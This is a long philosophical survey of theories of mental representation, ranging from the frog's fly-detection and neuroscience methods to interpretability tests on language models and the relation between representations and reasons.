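Frances Egan accepts most of Shea's account but thinks he is wrong to pick out a single content. A fly, a nutritious flying object and a small dark moving thing all make the frog's cells fire, and these are all objective facts. Shea prefers "nutritious flying object" because it gives the simplest explanation of how the frog gets nutrients. Egan objects that a theorist's preference for simple explanations can't determine what a frog's brain represents.

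Shea replies that explanations depend on objective relations in the world, so the choice isn't up to the theorist. The frog gives this some support. If its cells fire and it swallows something small and dark that contains no nutrients, it gets no food, whereas something nutritious feeds it even if pale and rather large. So whether the object is food affects how well the frog eats in a way that size and colour don't, regardless of which explanation anyone finds simple.

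But we have assumed that the frog's task is to get nutrients, and Egan points out that Shea's explanation is the most transparent only if we describe the task that way. If we said the task was to catch small moving things, the third description would be the most direct. Papineau's idea of specific functions might help, but the tongue-flicking system catches small moving things, catches flies and obtains food all at once, and it isn't obvious which of these is its specific function. So the worry about the theorist's interests becomes a worry about whether functions are determinate. This worry is much less serious for the alarm, because predators and harmless shadows occurred separately often enough for selection to treat them differently.

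Egan also doubts that explanations need content. Shea argues that representations let us group many different stimuli and movements that lead to the same result. She replies that we can do this by saying that one internal state correlates with something in the world and another leads to some outcome. In her view, saying that the first state *represents* that thing is a convenient summary, which she calls a gloss. Shea answers, much as Artiga does about the moth in the pheromone trap, that this concedes his point. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal because, she says, the correlations and functions explain the frog's success without anyone having to choose a content.

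In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends content while accepting Egan's standards. She agrees that content belongs to a scientific theory only if the theory distinguishes states partly by their content and an objective relation fixes that content. Egan thinks neuroscience fails both tests. Scientists identify certain cells in the visual system by the calculation they perform, which sharpens gradual changes in brightness, and the cells could perform the same calculation in circumstances where we would give them a different content. A scientist might also say that activity in the fusiform gyrus represents a face, though the activity correlates just as well with a face-like shape or with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, the scientist says "face" because that is what readers care about.

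Heemskerk replies that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition does distinguish states by their contents, and that a change in content would change either what the system does or how it does it. On his account, the content is fixed by what the states encode and what the system can decode from them, neither of which depends on what the researchers want to communicate.

This is a good answer to the claim that content is always a gloss, though Heemskerk defends the answer only for some parts of neuroscience. It may not help Millikan or Shea much with the frog. If content depends on what a system can discriminate, and the frog can't distinguish food from a moving pellet, then its state seems to be about small moving things, as Neander said.

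## How researchers test whether a state is used

If use fixes what a state is about, then a claim about its content needs evidence that something downstream uses it. Researchers often have to make do with less. Baker and colleagues arrange the four properties they distinguish into three levels, according to what a scientist requires before calling a state a representation:

- At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about.
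- At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that a downstream system could readily use.
- At Level 3, the state must actually affect what happens downstream.

They don't think Level 3 is always the right choice. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet do anything with it, but the memory may become useful as they learn the language. A researcher who studies learning would want to count the memory, but Level 3 excludes it. The levels also differ in what a researcher can say about error and content.

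At Level 1, a state cannot misrepresent anything. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, to simplify, that an outlet produces exactly the same activity as a real face in the fusiform face area, a part of the fusiform gyrus that responds strongly to faces. At Level 1, this activity represents "a face or something that looks like one", so it is correct in both cases, which is the disjunction problem again.

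Level 2 allows for error by adding an assumption about either the area's task or the system that reads its activity. If the area's task is to identify other people, then its response to an outlet is a mistake. Alternatively, faces and outlets may produce slightly different patterns, but the system that reads them is too simple to separate them perfectly, so it classifies some outlets as faces. Either way, the content depends on the assumption. Two researchers who assume different tasks will attribute different contents to the same activity, and Level 2 provides no way to decide between them.

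At Level 3, researchers start with a particular mistake and look for the state that caused it. If someone's hand closes on empty air, they look for a state whose effect would have been appropriate if an object had been there. Baker and colleagues point out that a mistake can also come from misuse of a state. A person in prism glasses still has good visual information about where an object is, but the systems that control reaching use it wrongly. On this description, the fault lies in the connection between vision and movement, and the visual state may be fine.

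Evidence that a state is used doesn't by itself settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that certain cells drive the frog's snapping, but philosophers still disagree about whether those cells represent food. Even so, a use-based theory can't be applied to a state without such evidence.

At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some had a higher level in mind than they used in print, but nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe the states they study are used, while publishing evidence only that the information is present.

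### What decoding and similarity analysis show

In a decoding study, researchers record neural activity while an animal or person looks at many different things. They train a program to use this activity to predict what the subject was looking at, and test it on recordings that weren't used in training. The program is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a linear program succeeds, the information is present in the activity in a form that is easy to extract.

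A more powerful program could succeed even with the retina's output, so we would learn little about format from its success. A stage of processing that depends only on the stage before it can't contain more information about the world than that earlier stage. The later stages of vision are useful because they put the information into a better format.

Decoding can help show where in the brain information has a particular format. A linear decoder can detect from scans of the fusiform face area whether someone is looking at a face. Scans of a region further forward in the temporal lobe are more useful for identifying whose face it is. But if a decoder fails, the information may still be there in a different format, or in a pattern too fine or too brief for the scanner to detect.

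A successful program may also have picked up the wrong thing. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate this with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let *s* be the ripeness of an apple and *r* the activity in some part of the person's brain. Two of their measures are:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

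specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

H is the uncertainty about a quantity, in bits, and I(s; r) is how much learning either s or r reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose that half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is 1 bit. The brain area has four equally common patterns of activity, two of which occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. We can therefore be certain from the pattern whether an apple is ripe, so I(s; r) is 1 bit and sensitivity is 1. But H(r) is 2 bits, so specificity is only ½, because half of the variation in the activity is unrelated to ripeness.

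If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, an area that responded only to colour would score just as well. To rule this out, Pohl and colleagues recommend using apples that can be green when ripe. Researchers can then check whether the activity still differs between ripe and unripe green apples, and whether it stays the same when the colour changes but the ripeness doesn't (*invariance*).

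Representational similarity analysis compares two systems that may have nothing physically in common, such as a brain and an artificial network. Suppose researchers show both systems two faces and a house. In the brain, the two faces produce patterns that are 1 unit apart, and each is 5 units from the pattern for the house. In the network, the faces are 2 units apart, and they are 9 and 10 units from the house. The two sets of distances are in different units, but both systems put the faces close together and the house far away. Agreement like this across hundreds of images is good evidence that the two systems organise information similarly.

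None of these methods shows that anything downstream uses the information. For instance, a linear decoder can recover the angle from which an object appears from the middle layers of an image-recognition network whose only task is to identify objects. The later layers might not use this information, or they might use the same activity in a way that the researchers haven't thought of. In a brain, activity can spill over from an area that guides a decision into a neighbouring area that doesn't. The neighbouring area would then carry information about the stimulus and the decision without contributing to the decision.

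Researchers can get better evidence that the brain uses a state by holding the stimulus constant. In a study that Pohl and colleagues describe, subjects saw an ambiguous image of a transparent rotating cylinder, which seemed to change direction spontaneously. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual region of the brain that responds to motion, predicted which direction they would report. The image was the same whichever direction they reported, so it couldn't explain why MT activity matched the reports. But something else in the brain might have influenced both, so a stronger test has to change MT activity directly.

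### Stimulating and damaging the brain

Many neurons in visual area MT respond most strongly to motion in one particular direction. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome worked with monkeys trained to report the overall direction of a field of moving dots, and used an electrode to stimulate neurons that responded most strongly to one direction. The monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction, although the stimulation changed nothing on the screen.

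The monkeys' errors shifted toward the stimulated neurons' preferred direction, as they should if downstream systems treat activity in those neurons as a sign of motion in that direction. If the current had simply disrupted the monkeys' vision, we would expect more errors of every kind.

In 1988, Newsome and Paré used chemicals to damage MT in monkeys, which impaired the monkeys' perception of motion specifically. Beckers and Hömberg got a similar result in people in 1992 by using magnetic pulses to suppress V5, the human counterpart of MT. Stimulation experiments show that activity in MT can influence what an animal reports. The damage and suppression studies also show that the animal normally relies on the area.

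Stimulation can also help distinguish areas that carry similar information. A decoder might find information about direction in both MT and the lateral intraparietal area, which lies further along the path from vision to eye movements. Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area changed how quickly monkeys reported a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that the area represents how strong the evidence for a direction is, whereas MT represents the direction itself.

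Schalk and colleagues reported in 2017 that electrically stimulating the fusiform face area made a person see face-like images. Barton and colleagues had earlier found that damage to the area impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities. Baker and colleagues count these results as Level 3 evidence because they show more than that the area's activity differs between faces and other things.

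Damage alone would be weaker evidence. A stroke can change how an animal behaves without our learning anything about what the damaged tissue represented, just as cutting a power cable changes what a computer does. So the most informative experiments produce an effect that matches a specific content. Stimulating face cells makes people see faces, and stimulating place cells for the start of a track made mice in Robinson's experiment keep running as if they had further to go.

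Interventions in the brain are also coarse, which makes it hard to identify the vehicle. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* uses the example of the engram, the change in the brain that stores a memory. Some researchers think engrams are groups of neurons, others that they are connections between neurons, and others that they are molecules such as RNA. An experimenter who reactivates a group of neurons also affects their connections and their chemistry. The animal may then behave as if it remembers, but we can't tell from this which candidate carries the memory. Even if we settle on groups of neurons, we have no obvious way to decide where one group ends. Mace thinks the usual solution, repeating the experiment with different tools, doesn't work here because we must already know what the vehicle is to recognise it a second time.

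This also limits what the MT experiments show. Something in the stimulated tissue influences the monkey's judgement, but the current affects all of the many cells in that tissue.

### Removing information from a language model

Artificial networks don't have this practical problem. Researchers can record every number in a network and change any of them. What they lack is an obvious way to tell what the numbers mean to the rest of the network. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, addresses this by turning three ideas from the philosophy of representation into tests. A pattern of activity in a language model represents some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, if it meets these criteria:

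- **Information.** The activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity can get the property wrong.

Researchers use decoding to test whether a model's activity carries information about a property. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict the property from the activity. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity carries the information.

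To test for use, they remove the information and watch what the rest of the model does. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activity, so nobody knows what would count as removing the information for them. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the later layers:

1. Train several probes for the property, choosing kinds of probe that plausibly resemble the way the later layers could read it.
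2. Change the activity so that all of these probes become less certain about the property.
3. Check that probes for other properties still make almost the same predictions as before.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activity. If its output gets worse in the way we would expect, the model was using the information.

Harding illustrates the last step with an imagined case. A language model has to continue a sentence that begins "the man with the children". It gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. We can measure the model's uncertainty between the two verbs as

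−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

We then remove the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model was using this information, the probabilities of the two options should move towards 50 per cent each.

Suppose instead that the model now gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent. This may be a worse continuation, but the model still treats the subject as singular. We have probably interfered with its information about tense, so the third step must have failed. The model has to get worse at the part of the task that required the information, so a drop in performance alone is not enough.

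The third criterion works in the opposite direction, starting from a mistake. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activity represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the activity so that the probes classify the word as a noun, and leave everything else unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activity misrepresented the word. This ties the error to how later layers use the activity, as Level 3 requires.

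Real experiments only approximate these steps. In a common method, researchers train a linear probe, delete the part of the activity that it relies on, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. Harding points out two weaknesses. A more complicated probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards. The later layers might recover it too, so researchers who find no effect may have missed a real use. The deletion can also remove information about other properties, which might produce an effect even when the model wasn't using the property being tested.

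Researchers can also copy in the activity from a sentence that differs only in the relevant property. But this assumes that the model represented the second sentence correctly, which is part of what they wanted to find out. If they change an early layer, later layers may compensate for the missing information, or the altered activity may be so unlike anything the model normally produces that the model behaves strangely.

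Harding concludes that an experiment gives stronger evidence the closer it comes to the ideal. If researchers can never change the model's information about one property without changing its information about another, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of the two the activity represents. The tests can therefore show that a model uses some information even when the content of the activity remains indeterminate.

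### Matching a network to an algorithm

Removing one piece of information shows that it matters, but not how the model combines it with other information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a way to test a hypothesis about the whole process.

Their example is a puzzle that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being the same or different. Two identical shapes and two identical faces get a "yes". So do two different shapes and two different faces. People and chimpanzees can learn this, but researchers haven't got pigeons to do it. An obvious method has three steps:

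- B₁ registers whether the first two objects match.
- B₂ registers whether the second two match.
- C gives the answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

To find out whether a network uses this method, we first propose which parts of the network correspond to B₁, B₂ and C. Then we change those parts and see whether the network behaves as the method predicts. The method is a *causal abstraction* of the network if this always works. In symbols, with L for the network, H for the method and i for a change to the network,

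τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the method, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the method. We can change the network, run it and translate the result with τ, or translate the change with ω and run the method with the translated change. Both procedures must give the same result for every permitted change.

Geiger and colleagues show how this works with a small network that they built by hand. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. Let the third and fourth be the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Two units in the next layer compare them:

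h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Both units are 0 if the faces match; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. We therefore propose that these two units together correspond to B₂, with equal values indicating a match. Another two units do the same for the shapes and correspond to B₁. The remaining layers output 0 for "yes" and a value above 0 for "no".

Suppose we now give the network two matching shapes, along with a smile and a frown. The face units are 1 and 0, and the answer is "no". We then run the network on two smiles, which sets both face units to 0. We copy those two values into the first run and let it continue. The output falls to 0, so the answer becomes "yes", although the inputs still include a smile and a frown. The method predicts this result if we change B₂ to "match". We can also say that the face units now misrepresent the faces, since they register a match when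 there isn't one and this makes the answer wrong.

In 2024 Geiger, Icard and others looked for the same method in a network that had learned to solve the puzzle. They couldn't find it in any set of individual units, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information. They did find it after a rotation, that is, by looking at particular mixtures of the units' activity instead of the units themselves.

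Once we allow this, we have to decide which mixtures are acceptable. In one hypothetical circuit, a component D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. Another component, D₁, registers whether the first two objects match, but has no effect on the answer. Nothing in the circuit compares the second two objects separately. Yet if we define "B₂" as whether D₁ and D₂ have the same value, it always correctly indicates whether the second two objects match. We can even manipulate "B₂" and get the effects that the three-step method predicts, though this takes complicated changes, such as replacing the entire function that D₂ computes. Geiger and colleagues say that this circuit meets all three of Harding's criteria.

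The problem is general. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if we allow any translation, a network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for solving it. The proof assumes only that the network is large enough and that little information is lost from one layer to the next. This resembles the liberality problem, except that the evidence here comes from interventions, not just correlations.

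Geiger and colleagues don't see the result as a disaster, because the translations would let us control the network in terms we understand, which is part of what we want from an explanation. Sutter's group also found the translations very hard to identify in practice, even though the group knew they must exist.

But Geiger and colleagues think we usually want to know what a system will do in new cases, and the choice of translation matters for predicting that. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by the three-step method, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too, by reusing the comparison that worked for faces. We have no reason to expect this of the circuit with D₁ and D₂, because it contains no separate comparison to reuse. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that identifying causal variables in language models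 by simple linear translations helped predict how a model would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task.

Testing a state on new inputs seems right for a theory of use, because almost any activity can look like a representation if we choose how to divide up the system after seeing what it does. If the same state keeps doing the same job on new inputs, we have some evidence that the division reflects how the system is organized.

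### Whether different models come to represent the same things

Large models with different designs and training data often organise their information in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that this happens because the models are all approaching a single accurate picture of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the changing things we see reflect an unchanging reality.

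Researchers use a form of similarity analysis to compare models. For each model, they measure how similar its internal activity is for every pair of inputs, then compare the results between models. Landau and Keren report that the agreement increases as models become larger and perform better on standard tests, even between models that handle different kinds of data.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) reply that some of this agreement would occur by chance. They proved that as models grow, so does the number of accidental correlations between their activity and other things. To see why this matters, suppose that two small models have an agreement score of 0.30 and two large ones score 0.45. We might then shuffle the inputs, so that any remaining agreement must be accidental, and find that the small models still score 0.05 and the large ones 0.20. Subtracting these leaves 0.25 in both cases, and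 the apparent growth has gone. (These figures are only an illustration.)

When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, many of the reported effects disappeared, but some agreement remained. On their interpretation, which they call Aristotelian, models may come to share local structure that is useful for their tasks without converging on a picture of reality as a whole.

Landau and Keren argue that the stronger hypothesis wouldn't follow even if all the agreement were genuine. Similarity analysis compares patterns of activity with one another, but doesn't show what either model's activity is about. If two models each had a state that responded to dogs and also to horses in poor light, the states would agree perfectly, but we still wouldn't know whether either represented dogs.

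In model stitching, researchers run the first few layers of one model, feed the resulting activity into the later layers of another, and measure how well the combination performs. They usually need a connecting layer between the two, which must be simple enough that it doesn't solve the task itself. If performance barely drops, the second model's later layers can use the first model's activity in place of their usual input. This is better evidence of a shared representation than similar distances are, because it tests whether later layers can use the activity. But it is only evidence that the two states are interchangeable for a certain task. It doesn't establish what content they share, which depends on whatever fixes the content of either one.

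### Representations or causal mediators

Pohl and colleagues add functionality as a fourth dimension alongside sensitivity, specificity and invariance. Neural activity is functional if the brain uses its information downstream. They think the best evidence for this comes from interventions like the MT experiments. Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer object that this standard is too low. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that calling such activity a representation adds nothing to calling it a causal mediator, a state through which a stimulus affects behaviour. They think a claim about representation should depend on further evidence, such as how higher-level computational operations consume the state.

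The hormone vasopressin does well on all four dimensions when we apply them outside the brain, at least on Butlin's simplifying assumptions. It also seems to meet Harding's three criteria, since correcting a misleading level of the hormone would improve what the kidneys do. Yet Butlin's purely causal explanation of the kidneys still seems just as informative as one that treats the hormone level as a representation.

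Pohl and colleagues set out to organise the kinds of evidence that neuroscientists already use, and they could reply that they never meant to define representation. They also say that a full understanding of functionality requires following information from the senses to behaviour. They cite a study by Wilming and colleagues in which people made a visual judgement and pressed a button with the left or right hand. The researchers traced the signal from early visual areas, through areas that accumulated the evidence and turned it into a plan, to the movement, and found that activity related to the choice fed back into the visual areas. This is much closer to showing how the brain uses a state, and it suggests that the two sides disagree more about how soon to use the word "representation" than about which experiments are worth doing.

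Another reply is that the word "representation" is useful even for simple sensory states. Light from a face passes through the air and the eye before it affects the fusiform gyrus, and all of these stages are causes of the activity there. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that by saying the activity represents a face, neuroscientists justify their interest in the face and their neglect of the stages in between. It compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. But Krakauer and Ramsey could accept this argument, because it only explains why the word is convenient. Mace, replying to a reader who asked what the word adds, agreed that causal organisation provides much of the real explanation, and said that talk of representation helps researchers connect that organisation with things outside the brain.

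A different approach begins with behaviour. Aizawa argues in *Evidence for Representation* that scientists can infer representations by abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain what we observe. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have "cognitive maps", because this explained how they found their way through mazes. Nobody recorded from a place cell until John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky did so in 1971, and their discovery fitted the idea Tolman had drawn from behaviour.

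The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought inferences like Tolman's were worthless, because a psychologist can always invent an inner state with the properties needed to explain a behaviour. Aizawa answers that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used this kind of inference, called abduction, in their Nobel Prize-winning work on how nerve cells fire, so empiricists shouldn't reject it altogether. He admits that one good example doesn't justify every such inference. He also thinks philosophers have hardly begun to explain how behavioural evidence and single-cell recordings support each other.

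Abduction makes it reasonable to look for representations before we can observe them. But Krakauer and Ramsey offer a rival explanation, that the state is a causal mediator, and Aizawa distinguishes abduction from a theory of how to choose between rivals. To choose between these two, we need behaviour that they explain differently. Rats in a maze may provide it if they can use what they have learned to take new routes, which would be hard to explain as a chain of fixed responses. A rat that always took the same route would be much weaker evidence for a representation.

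Researchers could put MT to a similar test. Suppose a monkey learned to report upward motion by looking left on some trials and right on others, and found out which to do only after the dots had disappeared. Experimenters could then stimulate neurons that prefer upward motion. If the stimulation merely triggered a movement, it should push the monkey's eyes the same way each time. If it instead favoured whichever movement currently meant "up", the brain must have combined its effect with the rule for that trial. The kidneys do not combine vasopressin's effect with a changing rule in this way. A critic could still describe the MT activity as a complicated mediator, but would have to mention upward motion to explain why the same stimulation led to such different movements.

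## Representations that give reasons

Experiments may eventually show that a monkey's brain uses activity in visual area MT as a sign of upward motion. We would know what the activity represents, but not whether the monkey had a reason to look where it did. The same question arises for people's subpersonal states, such as activity in the early visual cortex. If someone can't consider a content or draw any conclusion from it, it is hard to see how that content could be one of their reasons.

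### Three uses of the word "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three uses of the word "reason". A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acts. If a corrupt minister introduced the tax because it would help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that would be her motivating reason, although it doesn't count in favour of the tax. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened. Rust can be the reason why a bridge collapsed, even though bridges don't act for reasons.

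Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. His jealousy helps explain the killing, but his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. When he deliberates, he thinks about what he believes she has done, not about his own state of mind. That is why most philosophers now say that a motivating reason is a fact or supposed fact, usually about the world, and not a mental state. A representation gives someone a reason by making such a fact or supposed fact available to them. Since Desdemona was faithful, philosophers disagree about whether Othello acted for a false reason or only for something he mistook for a reason. On either view, his false belief guided him much as a true one would have.

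There can also be normative reasons that nobody represents. Judith Thomson imagined that, through an unforeseeable coincidence, turning on your light will cause a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. This seems to count against touching the switch. Some philosophers reply that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if it falls within your perspective, for instance because you know it. On either view, you can't leave the switch alone *for* that reason until you find out about it.

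### What a representation must do

A representation can give someone a reason to act on only if its content is available to that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require at least that the person believe the consideration, and some require that they know it. Suppose you glance at a stopped clock, read five o'clock and leave for an appointment. It happens to be five o'clock, but some philosophers say that this fact didn't guide you, because you were only right by luck. Dustin Locke disagrees, using the example of a man who drives towards a real barn in a district full of fake ones. The man arguably doesn't know that it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a fake, but Locke thinks the fact that it is a barn still guides him.

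The person must also be able to use the content in inferences. For example, not having time to vacuum later is a reason to vacuum now only if the house needs vacuuming today, so you have to be able to combine those two thoughts. The visual system combines information in a similar way when it works out depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, but people can't normally use those differences as premises in their own thinking. Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that states like the ones representing these differences are not beliefs, partly because they are cut off from most of the inferences a person makes.

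Finally, the person must be able to respond to contrary evidence. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski quote Fodor's comparison of Macbeth with a frog. Macbeth is sometimes startled by the mere appearance of a dagger, but he can find out that he was wrong, whereas Fodor thought a frog had no way of telling flies from pellets. This requirement can't apply to perception in quite the same way as to belief. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them, so for perception the requirement is that we can stop believing what we seem to see.

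Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue that rational agents must sometimes misrepresent. In their example, a student named Alice waits for a bus that the company cancelled the day before. Waiting won't get her to the university, so either she is irrational or she has a false belief about the bus. She seems perfectly rational, so she must have the false belief. They extend the argument to a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has removed.

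The argument depends on the claim that Alice's false belief gave her a reason to wait. If a hidden state in her brain had simply steered her to the bus stop, the falsity of that state would explain why she ended up in the wrong place but wouldn't make her behaviour reasonable. The dog seems more like Alice than like someone steered in this way, but it is harder to say why.

### Reasons and causes

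One tradition holds that no causal account could explain what it is to have a reason. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that it was "a radical mistake" to think we could analyse facts about knowledge entirely in other terms. He argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. On this view, a thermometer can respond reliably to the temperature without knowing anything, because it can't justify or retract its reading.

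Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, uses this idea against Egan, who thinks that content is only a convenient gloss on causal explanations in science. Chirimuuta agrees that such explanations should mention only causes. But if science leaves out reasons from the start, their absence from its theories gives us no grounds for thinking them less real than causes. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that we can't always separate reasons from causes in practice. When we attribute beliefs to people, we predict what they will do and judge whether it is rational. People adjust their behaviour to meet standards of rationality, which makes them easier to predict.

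In 1963, Donald Davidson gave a strong argument against completely separating reasons from causes. Suppose you have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: you won't have time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. You might act on only one of them. Both count in favour of vacuuming from your point of view, so something else must distinguish the one you act on. Davidson concluded that it is the one that caused the action. Chirimuuta can accept this as long as being a reason involves more than being a cause.

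If reasons are causes, we still need to know whether their content makes any difference. A soprano who sings the word "break" may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word has nothing to do with it. Fred Dretske, who used a similar example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), worried that brain states might move the body in the same way, through their electrical and chemical properties alone. His solution was learning. Suppose a young bird eats a poisonous orange butterfly and is sick:

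1. The sight of the butterfly produced a state in the bird's brain that occurs mostly when such butterflies are near.
2. The bird ate the butterfly and became ill because it was poisonous.
3. The illness changed the bird's brain so that the same state now makes it hold back.
4. The change happened because the state indicated butterflies of that kind. What the state indicated therefore helps to explain why it now causes the bird to hold back.

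The state also acquires the function of indicating those butterflies, so it can misrepresent a harmless insect that looks similar. In Dretske's view, what a detector indicated to an animal's ancestors can explain why the animal was born with a certain connection, but it isn't the animal's own reason for its behaviour. He would therefore treat the bird's learned caution differently from a cricket's innate response to ultrasound.

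Dretske shows how content could matter to what an animal does, but learning alone doesn't seem to be enough for having a reason. In 1962 Adrian Horridge found that even headless cockroaches could learn to keep a leg raised to avoid electric shocks. Some state in the nerves controlling the leg presumably came to cause the movement because of what it indicated about the leg's position. It would be strange to say that this gave the leg or the headless cockroach a reason to move. Dretske could require a richer system of beliefs and desires, but that extra requirement would then explain much of why the state gives a reason.

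### Whether we can recognise what an experience represents

Seeing a lemon on the table seems to give us a reason to believe that there is one there. A natural explanation is that the experience represents a lemon and we accept what it represents. In *The Silence of the Senses* (2004), Travis argues that this explanation is mistaken, because perceptual experience doesn't represent anything as being so. Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, lists four conditions that Travis thinks his opponents' notion of representation must meet:

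- The experience represents things as being a certain way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate.
- It has a face value, which the person can accept or reject.
- The person receives this content in perception and doesn't supply it by making a judgement.
- The person can recognise what the experience represents.

According to Wilson, the recognition condition requires only that people have some grasp, perhaps an implicit one, of how things would have to be for the experience to be accurate, so that they could use its content in reasoning. They don't have to be able to describe the content or know whether it is accurate.

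Travis argues that nothing about the way things look could make such a content recognisable. A lemon, a wax lemon and a lemon-shaped bar of soap all look alike, so we can't tell from their shared look which of them the experience represents. A thing can also look like a lemon in the sense that the available evidence suggests it is one. In Wilson's example, Arvo takes an object for a lemon but would have taken it for soap if he had seen it in a chemist's shop. Looks in this second sense do pick out a single content, but which one depends on what Arvo believes about his surroundings, so the content belongs to his judgement and not to his visual experience.

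One reply is that the experience represents only that something has a lemonish appearance. Wilson points out that this makes the experience accurate whenever anything looks that way, including soap and wax, so Arvo learns very little about the world from it. Tyler Burge instead rejects the recognition condition, holding that an experience can represent something even if the person can't tell what it represents. But Wilson thinks this severely limits the role the content can play in the person's conscious life, and makes it much like the content of early visual states, which Travis never denied.

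Wilson doesn't think the argument rules out content in experience altogether, but he uses it to distinguish the question of what fixes an experience's content from the question of what makes that content available to the person. Theories such as Millikan's answer the first by appealing to facts like evolutionary history, which people can't discover by examining their own experience. People can still know what they are thinking about without knowing such facts, just as they thought about water long before anyone knew its chemistry. But explaining how a content came about doesn't by itself explain how the person gets to use it, and Wilson complains that philosophers have hardly discussed the second question.

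If Travis is right, experience gives us reasons by making us aware of objects, and we represent them only when we judge what they are. Burge can still say that perceptual states have content, but he would need a further account of how they justify beliefs. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that he might find one in externalism, the view that what justifies a belief need not be accessible to the person who holds it.

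### Consciousness as the source of content or of reasons

Another possible answer is that contents become available to us by being conscious. Some philosophers go further and hold that consciousness gives mental states their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes three versions of this view. On the strong version, a state has content only if conscious experience constitutes that content. This makes it hard to explain how you can believe that grass is green while you are thinking about something else. On the more popular moderate version, other states can also have content if they get it at least partly from conscious ones. On the weak version, some states get their content from consciousness, but others may get it in another way.

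Terence Horgan and John Tienson support the view by describing what it is like to see a red pen on a table. The red seems to belong to the pen, and the pen seems to lie at a certain place in a room. They think we couldn't have this experience without representing things as being roughly this way. They also imagine two creatures whose conscious lives are exactly alike. These creatures would share many perceptual contents, so they would share many beliefs about what they see, and hence many beliefs about other things. This conflicts with theories on which representation requires a history of use, since Swampman, who has no such history, could have a conscious life exactly like that of someone who does.

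Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, objects that supporters of this view haven't explained how an experience represents anything beyond itself. For example, they haven't explained why an experience with a "squarish" character represents square objects. They can't appeal to the experience's causes or history without giving up their main idea. Ott thinks the best remaining option is that the experience somehow resembles square things, though he admits this sounds strange.

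Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, denies that experience represents anything by its own nature. On his view, an experience of a yellow ball has a certain felt structure but represents a ball only because of how such experiences are connected with the surroundings. Angela Mendelovici asks him to consider a brain in a vat that receives all its signals from a computer. Its experiences match states of the computer quite well, yet the brain seems wrong about what its world is like. Papineau finds this example forceful but doesn't see how the character of the experience alone could determine what the world would have to be like for the brain to be right.

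One can accept his account of content and still give consciousness a role in justification. In the review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz describes the view that having an experience with a certain conscious content by its nature gives you a reason to believe that content. He also notes that some philosophers think only conscious individuals have any reasons for belief. That could be true even if consciousness had nothing to do with what most states represent.

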